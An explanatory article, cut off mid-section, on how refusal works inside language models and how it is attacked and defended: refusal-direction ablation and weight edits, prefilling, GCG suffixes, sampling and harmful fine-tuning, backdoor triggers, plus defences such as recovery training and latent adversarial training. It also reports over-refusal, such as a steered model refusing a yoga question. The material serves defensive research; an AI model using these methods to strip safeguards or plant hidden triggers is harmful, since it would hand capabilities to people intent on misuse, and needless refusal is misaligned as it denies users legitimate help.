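# Making refusals in language models robust to attacks on internal representations

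## How refusal works inside a language model and what can break it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests. A user who asks for help building a weapon normally gets a short apology and perhaps a safer alternative. Researchers call this behaviour refusal, and developers rely on it to keep capable models from helping people who mean harm. Refusal is easy to remove from many models. Since 2024, researchers have shown that a small change to the numbers a model computes internally can switch refusal off while leaving the rest of the model working. Others have tried to train refusals that survive such changes.

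### How a model learns to refuse

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token on a very large amount of text. After this phase, called pretraining, the model has broad knowledge but does not consistently answer questions, let alone refuse them. A second phase, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant.

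Refusal comes mostly from post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case one with examples of safe behaviour. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring replies less likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the same order of phases and mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model that has no safeguards. So a model can be able to answer a harmful request without having learned to refuse it, and refusal training mainly affects whether the model gives the answer.

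Developers have also changed which replies they reward in training. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company's earlier production models learned to judge the prompt and then either comply fully or refuse. From GPT-5 on, the reward penalises unsafe content in the reply, more heavily for worse violations, and among safe replies it favours the helpful ones, including partial answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* shows o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, working through the company's written safety policies before refusing. Researchers have mostly studied the internal workings of refusal in smaller open models, so it is unclear how much of what follows applies to these newer schemes.

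### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector: a list of numbers, typically a few thousand of them. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on:

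x(l+1) = x(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the token's vector at layer l, a(l) is what attention adds to it, and m(l) is what the MLP adds. The vector that the layers update in this way is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. A refusal starts when the model gives a high probability to an opening such as "I'm sorry".

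A vector of four thousand numbers is a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed combination of the coordinates. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions, with an activation extending further along a direction the more strongly the concept is present in the text. Earlier work found directions for concepts including truth, sentiment and humour. Because the model's components only add to the residual stream, anyone with access to it can also add or subtract along these directions.

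### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a line for refusal. They took 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets). They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted:

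r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This is the difference in means. From several candidates they kept one vector r per model and tested it in two ways.

The first test was to add r to the activations while the model processed a harmless request. Models that would normally have answered began to refuse. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

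For the other test they removed the direction. Write r̂ for r scaled to length 1. Then r̂ᵀh is a single number, the extent of activation h along r̂, and direction ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (3, 4) on harmful requests and (1, 4) on harmless ones. The difference in means is r = (2, 0), so r̂ = (1, 0). A harmful request with activation h = (3, 4) has a component of 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3 along r̂. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) from h leaves h′ = (0, 4). The second coordinate, which might carry the topic of the request, doesn't change. A harmless request at (1, 4) also ends up at (0, 4), so later layers in this toy model receive the same vector for both requests and have no basis for refusing the harmful one. Adding r instead moves the harmless request to (1, 4) + (2, 0) = (3, 4), which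 is the same activation as the harmful request.

In real models, Arditi and colleagues applied the subtraction at every layer and every token so that no later component could write the direction back in. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the subtraction their refusal rates dropped and they produced unsafe answers. The group also showed that an edit to the weights, commonly called abliteration, has exactly the same effect and makes the change permanent. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% when given its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 79.9% without it. The higher figure is the relevant one because an attacker who holds the weights can leave the system prompt out.

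The edit did little other damage. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.4 points. But TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble what the models refuse.

Arditi and colleagues described their finding as more of an existence proof than a study of how best to extract the direction. They also noted that "refusal direction" is a functional label, since the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal can involve more than one direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that the model's written reasoning could push it toward or away from refusing, a step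 that the 2024 models did not have.

### Five kinds of attack

Ablation needs access to the model's internals, which most users of a commercial chatbot do not have. Attacks on refusal vary widely in the access they need and in what they change.

| Attack | Access it needs | What it changes | Models at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Ordinary use | The text of the request | Hosted and open-weight |
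| Prefilling | An interface that accepts the start of the reply | The first tokens of the reply | Open-weight, and hosted where the interface allows it |
| Activations | Control of the running model | The residual stream during computation; the stored weights stay the same | Open-weight |
| Direct weight edits | The weights | Selected parameters, with no further training | Open-weight |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a hosted fine-tuning service | Parameters, through further training | Open-weight, and hosted where the company sells fine-tuning |

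A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and outsiders reach it only through an interface (an API). Anyone can download and change an open-weight model. Li and colleagues assume the attacker can use only a hosted model's inference and fine-tuning interfaces, and they rank threats by how hard they are to defend against. Post-training reliably handles plain harmful requests. Manipulated prompts are harder to defend against, prefilling is generally more effective than manipulated prompts, and fine-tuning is the hardest to defend against. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, so a customer may weaken it by accident.

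Hosting a model rules out the two attacks that act directly on its internals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) treats activation editing as a realistic use of open weights, since anyone who runs a model on their own machine can also run their own code around it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use "tampering" to cover fine-tuning, activation steering, direct editing, and pruning, which deletes parts of the network. They also explain why safety depends more on refusal in an open model. A company that hosts a model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Anyone who downloads a model can switch the filters off, and nobody can recall the copies. Thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned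 specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation.

Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a defence can at most increase the amount of fine-tuning and data an attacker needs to tamper with an open-weight model.

Internal representations also matter for models whose weights are not public. Arditi and colleagues examined a prompt attack, a string that makes Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests when appended to them. With the string in place, the activations' component along the refusal direction was about as small as it is for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length had no such effect. They tested only one string on one small model, but the result suggests that some prompt attacks exploit the same weakness as ablation without access to the model's internals, and that a model with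 a sturdier internal representation might resist both.

### Fragility, and three meanings of "surface-level"

Representational fragility is the degree to which a small or low-dimensional change in activations turns refusal into compliance. The term leaves room for models to differ, and they do. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, call refusal "geometrically fragile" when it goes with a pattern of few dimensions that an intervention on selected directions can disrupt. They ablated several candidate directions in six models, and in four of them at least one candidate clearly lowered refusal. The difference in means worked best in Qwen and SOLAR, while Llama responded most to a direction that they had found by another method. Random directions left refusal close to where it started, so the damage depends on hitting the right line. (Their test was milder than the 2024 one: they removed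 each direction at a single layer, so the two models that held up might not have survived removal throughout.)

Writers on the subject often say that refusal is "surface-level", "skin-deep" or "shallow", and they mean at least three different things by it.

Safety training may change mainly the first few tokens of an answer and leave later positions much as they were. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) calls this "shallow alignment". Prefilling exploits this kind of weakness.

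Refusal may depend on few directions, or on few of the components that write to them. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) measured the share of components involved in four open models by removing the refusal direction from the output of some attention and MLP components and leaving the others alone. Intervening on 28–48% of the components before the chosen layer kept 88–101% of the full effect. Refusal in these models is therefore concentrated in a minority of those components, though far more than one, and in Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2 the remaining components still carried some of the signal.

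Language models may acquire refusal during post-training. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3, whose developer releases copies of the model from many points in training. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart before post-training, where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are unrelated. That is about twice the value for matched random directions, so a weak precursor existed, but post-training built most of the direction. The model's representation of moral content, by contrast, settled during pretraining, and post-training rotated it by about 40 degrees without rebuilding it. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction, the model stopped refusing, but its moral judgments hardly changed.

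A model can have one of these properties without the others. Developers could train refusal late and still spread it across many directions, or extend it through the whole reply while every token of it depends on a single direction in activation space. A fix for one property may therefore do nothing for another, so it is worth checking which one "deep" refers to in the title of a proposed defence. Researchers have localised some refusal behaviour in particular models, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that this does not show that all of a model's safe behaviour comes from a filter added at the end.

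### Measuring whether a defence works

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attacked model answers. A judge takes each request and reply and returns a yes or no on whether the reply counts as an answer. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model.

Automatic judges can disagree about which of two models is more vulnerable to an attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight judges the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama models had produced under GCG, an attack that optimises the prompt automatically. A human annotator found nearly equal success rates, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier put them at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the order. The classifier missed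 a batch of fake-news replies, and the moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The judges did agree when the difference was large, and all eight gave direction ablation a success rate 58 to 91 points higher than GCG's.

Rates from separate studies are harder still to compare. Arditi and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded 34.5% of the time on Llama-2 7B, while the annotator in Wan and colleagues' study counted 4.2%. Neither number is wrong, but the studies used different requests and different judges. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates support a conclusion only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures what the researchers care about. The number of attempts is a common source of error. An attack that works 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts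 about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so a study that counts the best of 50 will report a much higher rate than one that counts single tries.

A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much. As OpenAI notes in its account of safe-completions, a model that refuses everything is safe. Adding r to every activation would come close to that, but the model would then refuse harmless questions, such as those about yoga. The other basic measure is therefore over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The test requests need to be harmless but on sensitive subjects, because hardly any model refuses questions about everyday subjects such as pasta.

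Improving one of the two measures can worsen the other, even in a well-tuned product. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on plain requests, with no attack and without its additional production safeguards. Through the API with no system prompt, 94.67% of its replies to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused no benign requests. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, 99.53% of its replies to harmful requests were harmless, but it refused 0.34% of benign requests. Most people would accept that trade-off, but they can see it only if both rates are reported. *Alignment Is Local* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, combines the two measures into one robustness score, which is high only if a model is both hard to attack and willing to help.

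If a defence damages a model so badly that it produces gibberish, the model will still score perfectly on both measures under a judge that looks for harmful content, because gibberish is neither harmful nor a refusal. Evaluations therefore also need general tests such as MMLU.

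## 2024: the finding that refusal rests on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied models' replies rather than internal features such as the refusal direction. They found that safety training had changed the replies mainly over the first few tokens. A model that opens with "I cannot" will almost always go on to refuse, but if it is made to open differently, it often continues much as it would have without safety training. The paper was first released in June 2024, and its final version won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

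### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The argument draws on an older idea about post-training in general, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, with no reinforcement learning. Human raters judged its replies as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

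Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. These were enough to produce some refusals, but not reliably. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They found that reasoning keeps improving with more fine-tuning examples and that post-training can help a model use new knowledge. Part of the problem is that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, suggest measuring the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. They interpret the hypothesis as the claim that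 access to a pretrained model makes that program drastically shorter for many hard tasks. They found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that got strong results on some tasks, but getting the best performance from a model straight from pretraining could take a program of gigabytes. Post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude.

Qi and colleagues offer their finding as support for the hypothesis, but the finding could hold even if part of the hypothesis were false. A model could learn many new skills in post-training and still learn to refuse by changing only the first few words of its responses.

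### Comparing two models token by token

To find out where safety training affects a reply, Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which had only been pretrained. They took 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark and collected a harmful answer to each from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave each chat model and its base model the same instruction and the same opening of the harmful answer, and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the next token, repeating this at each position in the answer.

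Their measure was the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the aligned model and the base model give to token v. Suppose a reply could open only with "I" or "Sure". If the aligned model gives "I" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the base model does the reverse, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. If the two models give every token the same probability at some later position, the divergence there is 0.

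For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. But Qi and colleagues note that KL divergence measures how much two models differ, not which one is safer. Earlier researchers had also seen the difference fade in ordinary replies, and *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found, outside any safety setting, that most of what alignment changes is at the initial positions. Some of the decline may therefore have little to do with refusal, so the tests of what the models write are stronger evidence than the divergence.

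### A refusal opening does most of the work

These models usually begin their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's chat version with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues began the base models' replies with such openings and let the models continue. GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

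| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions, with no opening supplied, gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. Supplying a five-word opening therefore made two models without safety training look about as safe as their aligned counterparts. The strict threshold may make them look slightly safer than they are, since a reply with some harmful detail could score 4 and not count as harmful. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to comply, and a model learns that pattern in pretraining.

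Safety training can exploit this as a shortcut. Write x for the request, h for a harmful answer and h₁ for its first token. In the extreme case, training changes only the probability of that token:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁) = 0 × 1 = 0

The model now has no chance of producing the harmful answer unaided, yet it would complete the answer with certainty if someone supplied h₁.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods push models towards refusals that rest on the first few tokens. People who write demonstrations don't write replies that start helping with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, later pointed to the training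 signal, which weakens further into the reply.

### One weakness behind several attacks

Prefilling exploits the shortcut most directly. When prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens, in 57.0%.

GCG, the automatic prompt attack, also induces an agreeable opening, but does so by changing the request. It usually searches for text that makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely, and the model then writes the rest. Targeting the opening would work poorly if safety training had also changed what comes after it.

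An attacker can get harmful answers without any special text by changing the decoding settings, which govern how software picks a token from the model's probabilities. Looser settings pick unlikely tokens more often. If a refusal depends only on a short run of tokens at the start, some samples will miss those tokens by chance and can go on to answer the request. When each request was sampled many times and scored by its most harmful answer, this attack succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests.

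Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model no longer opens with a refusal. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small harmful dataset, the loss and the resulting updates were largest at the first few token positions, because the model's predictions differed most from the data there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

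They offer a similar but more tentative explanation for why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. Chat models learn to begin helpful replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while datasets for summarising or writing database queries go straight to the answer. Correcting that mismatch takes large updates at the first positions, and these may disturb the refusal openings too. The timing fits this explanation, since the model answered 22.1% of harmful requests after ten updates on a summarisation dataset and 25.5% after more than 600.

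Qi and colleagues don't claim that shallow alignment explains every attack. But *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that open-weight models newer than the ones they studied, including reasoning models, are still vulnerable to prefilling.

### Training on replies that start badly and recover

If the trouble is that models never practise refusing after a bad start, one remedy is to make them practise. Qi and colleagues built 256 sets of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. In training, the model receives the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. The result reads strangely, with a few words of compliance and then an abrupt "I cannot fulfill your request". They call these safety recovery examples. The training loss has two parts:

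L = α · E[−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

E is the average over the training data. The first part is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability after the harmful opening. It covers only the refusal tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the opening. The second part uses harmless requests x′ paired with the original model's answers y′, to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. Half the time k was 0, which is standard refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The weight α was 0.2.

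They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked it before and after.

| Attack and test set | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Decoding settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

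The gains against prefilling depended on the maximum k used in training. With a maximum of 5, a five-token prefill succeeded 3.0% of the time, but a 40-token prefill succeeded 41.8% of the time. With a maximum of 100, even a 160-token prefill succeeded only 6.7% of the time, so the protection extended somewhat beyond the depths used in training.

Recovery also helped against GCG, an attack the training did not include. Qi and colleagues attribute about 70% of the improvement on AdvBench to replies that began by complying and then switched to refusing, and the rest to outright refusals. Other attacks succeeded more often. One that presents requests as code succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%, and fine-tuning on harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 55.2%. Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's senior researchers, told O'Regan (2025) in *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*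 that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

The model lost little usefulness. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on MMLU and grade-school mathematics barely changed. These benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, though, and a model trained to break off mid-answer might do so on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

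### Holding the first tokens in place during fine-tuning

The second remedy is for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model but runs the training itself. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the customer's data. Qi and colleagues replaced its loss with one that limits how far each position can move:

L = E[ −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log [π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)] ) ]

Here yₜ is the t-th token of a training reply. π(yₜ) and π₀(yₜ) are the probabilities of that token, given everything before it, under the model in training and the original aligned model, respectively. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant βₜ sets how strongly the loss keeps π(yₜ) from moving away from π₀(yₜ) at position t.

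The gradient makes the effect easier to see. Each position gets its ordinary update multiplied by a weight, which works out as

wₜ = 2 / (1 + ρᵝ), with ρ = π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ) and β = βₜ

At the start ρ = 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If training makes a token ten times as likely as it was originally, the weight with β = 2 falls to 2/101, or about 0.02, and learning at that position nearly stops. With β = 0.1 the weight is still about 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later tokens.

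They tried three kinds of harmful fine-tuning data on two chat models. The table gives attack success rates.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary loss | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

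Customers could still teach the models most of what they wanted. Summarisation and database-query scores stayed within two points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's mathematics score was lower, at 37.4% instead of 41.7%, while Gemma's did not fall.

Placing the constraint on the early tokens was important. With a uniform β of 0.1 across all tokens, the harmful-answer attack succeeded 86.2% of the time. A uniform β of 2 blocked the attack but left Llama solving only 2.1% of the mathematics problems. Part of the protection also came from the learning rate, which the researchers raised gradually over the first ten updates so that early steps would not break the refusal openings before the constraint took hold. Without this warm-up, the harmful-answer attack succeeded 29.1% of the time and the obedient-persona attack 69.6%. On the harmless summarisation data, the warm-up alone cut Llama's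 attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint alone left it at 23.1%.

None of this protects an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them with the ordinary loss.

### Older models and unexamined activations

Llama-2 and Gemma were reasonable choices in 2024 but are now small and old, and only Llama-2-7B-Chat received the recovery training. Qi and colleagues had no access to the model's original safety data, so they added recovery examples to the finished model, which they regard as inferior to including them from the start. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern in three newer models, where a staged training method suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by 2.7 times as much as standard preference training did.

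A bigger gap is that the study measures output probabilities and not the activations that produce them. A model's activations may still encode that a reply is harmful long after this information has stopped affecting the next token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found evidence of this. When the researchers inserted certain tokens deep into a harmful reply, the activations at those tokens still carried a clear signal of harmfulness.

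The retrained model could also still depend on a single refusal direction to recover, and Qi and colleagues did not test the model with that direction ablated. DeepRefusal, a later defence, combines recovery examples with training in which the refusal direction is removed.

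## 2024 to 2025: adversarial training on activations

Recovery training gives a model text with a harmful opening and teaches it to refuse anyway. Another family of defences alters the model's activations during training. An automated search finds changes to the activations that push the model towards compliance, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite them. If refusal depends on a fragile internal signal, this looks like a direct way to make that signal more robust.

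The method descends from adversarial training, which researchers developed for image classifiers after finding that tiny changes to the pixels could fool them. At every step an attack looks for the change that most hurts the current model, and the developer trains the model to give the right answer despite it:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for the right answer and L for the loss, which is high when the model gets the answer wrong. The perturbation δᵢ is a change to the input, with length at most ε. The inner step (max) picks the δᵢ that raises the loss most, and the outer step (min) picks weights that keep that loss low.

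### The cost of searching over text

The gradient of the loss shows how to change each pixel of an image slightly to strengthen an attack. Text can't be changed slightly in this way, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An attacker who appends 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has to search among about 10⁹⁰ strings by trial and error.

R2D2, a method from the creators of the HarmBench set of harmful requests, trains against suffixes found by GCG despite the computation this takes. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, by Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, compares R2D2 with their own method, which perturbs vectors. To produce one adversarial example, R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes, which compute gradients, while their method needs 10 of each. A single weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2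 seconds with their method, but R2D2's batch was four times as large.

### Moving the search inside the model

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation to the activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model in two. The part f turns the input into activations at some layer, and the part g turns those activations into an output. The objective becomes

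min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The only change is where δ enters. Activations are continuous, so the search for δ can follow the gradient. Casper and colleagues also hoped that failures that are hard to trigger with text would be easier to trigger through activations, which represent concepts more abstractly. Training also covers some perturbed activations that no prompt could produce.

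A single training step is easiest to follow in the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. It starts from a harmful request x with two replies already written for it, a safe one s and an unsafe one u. The model processes the request, which gives the activations f(x). With the weights frozen, the search then adjusts δ to lower

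attack loss = −log P(u | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(s | f(x) + δ))

This loss is low when the model is likely to give the unsafe reply and unlikely to give the safe one. After each adjustment, the software shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer than that. Suppose ε = 1 and an adjustment produces δ = (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The search repeats the adjustment and any shrinking several times.

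Now δ stays fixed and the weights move. The loss has the same form with the two replies swapped:

defence loss = −log P(s | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(u | f(x) + δ))

If the perturbed model gives the safe reply a probability of 0.1 and the unsafe one 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.2 ≈ 3.9. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, it would be about 0.16. A separate term, computed on harmless requests with no perturbation, penalises the model for losing its ordinary behaviour. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total loss, and the next batch needs a new search for perturbations because the model has changed.

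### What the bound covers

The three methods from 2024 differ in where δ goes, what the search aims for and what ε limits.

| | Untargeted LAT (Casper and colleagues) | Targeted LAT (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Continuous embedding attacks (Xhonneux and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of δ | Residual stream at one layer (layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B) | Residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, prompt tokens only | The prompt's token embeddings, before the first layer |
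| Aim of the search | Raise the loss on the desired reply | Make a chosen harmful reply likely | Make a chosen harmful reply likely |
| Limit set by ε | Size of δ at that layer | Size of δ at each layer separately | Size of δ at each token separately |

An embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token before any layer has processed it. Each token's perturbation has its own limit, ε, so the total length of the perturbation can grow with the prompt, reaching √100 × ε = 10ε over 100 tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Deeper layers have no such obvious reference point, and Casper and colleagues found the size of a latent perturbation hard to interpret or to choose on principle. In practice, researchers try several values and keep the one that works best.

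A low loss at the end of training does not guarantee robustness, even to perturbations within the limit. The search follows gradients and may miss the most damaging δ, so the loss it finds is at most the true maximum and could be well below it. The objective gives no guarantee outside the limit. Direction ablation falls outside it because the component it removes can be longer than ε and because it also acts on the reply's activations. Casper and colleagues wanted models to cope with unforeseen inputs, and said explicitly that they were not defending against an attacker with access to the activations.

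The guarantee also doesn't cover requests outside the training set. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note that training lowers the worst-case loss around the prompts in a finite dataset. A model can learn to withstand an optimised attack string and still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues removed the limit ε and capped only the number of search steps, but still needed a wider range of prompts to close this gap.

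There is one relevant theorem, but it is about a much simpler system. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied linear transformers that solve regression problems from N examples in the prompt. If an attacker shifts M of those examples by up to ρ each, the expected error R satisfies

R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

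The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. Training with a larger ε makes the fraction smaller, so training against perturbed embeddings protects against changes to the input. But the last term doesn't shrink as ε grows, and nobody has proved a similar result for a chat model refusing harmful requests.

### Untargeted training and hidden triggers

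Casper and colleagues tested LAT mainly on trojans, also called backdoors. A trojan is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model by poisoning its training data. Trojans are hard to defend against because the developer doesn't know what to look for.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight trojans, each a trigger keyword that makes the model produce fixed nonsense text. They then tried to remove the trojans by training the model on 10,000 more desirable examples, none containing a trigger, while applying latent perturbations, embedding perturbations or random noise.

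With Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did for the same effect on ordinary text. With the BeaverTails dataset, embedding perturbations removed them better, although the trojans were identical. LAT was still better on BeaverTails at making the model forget harmful text.

In some configurations, training made the trojans more entrenched. Adversarial training had already strengthened a backdoor in Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiments. Here random noise had the same effect, so the adversarial search is probably not the cause, or at least not the only one. Because the triggers never appeared in the cleaning data, the loss did not directly penalise the model's response to them.

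Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their experiments provide little evidence about refusal under attack. They suggested giving the search a specific harmful target, and other researchers soon did.

### Targeted training against harmful replies

Sheshadri and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse, one without perturbations and one with perturbations to the embeddings and the four layers in the table above. The attack success rates for both versions are below, with two measures of ordinary performance.

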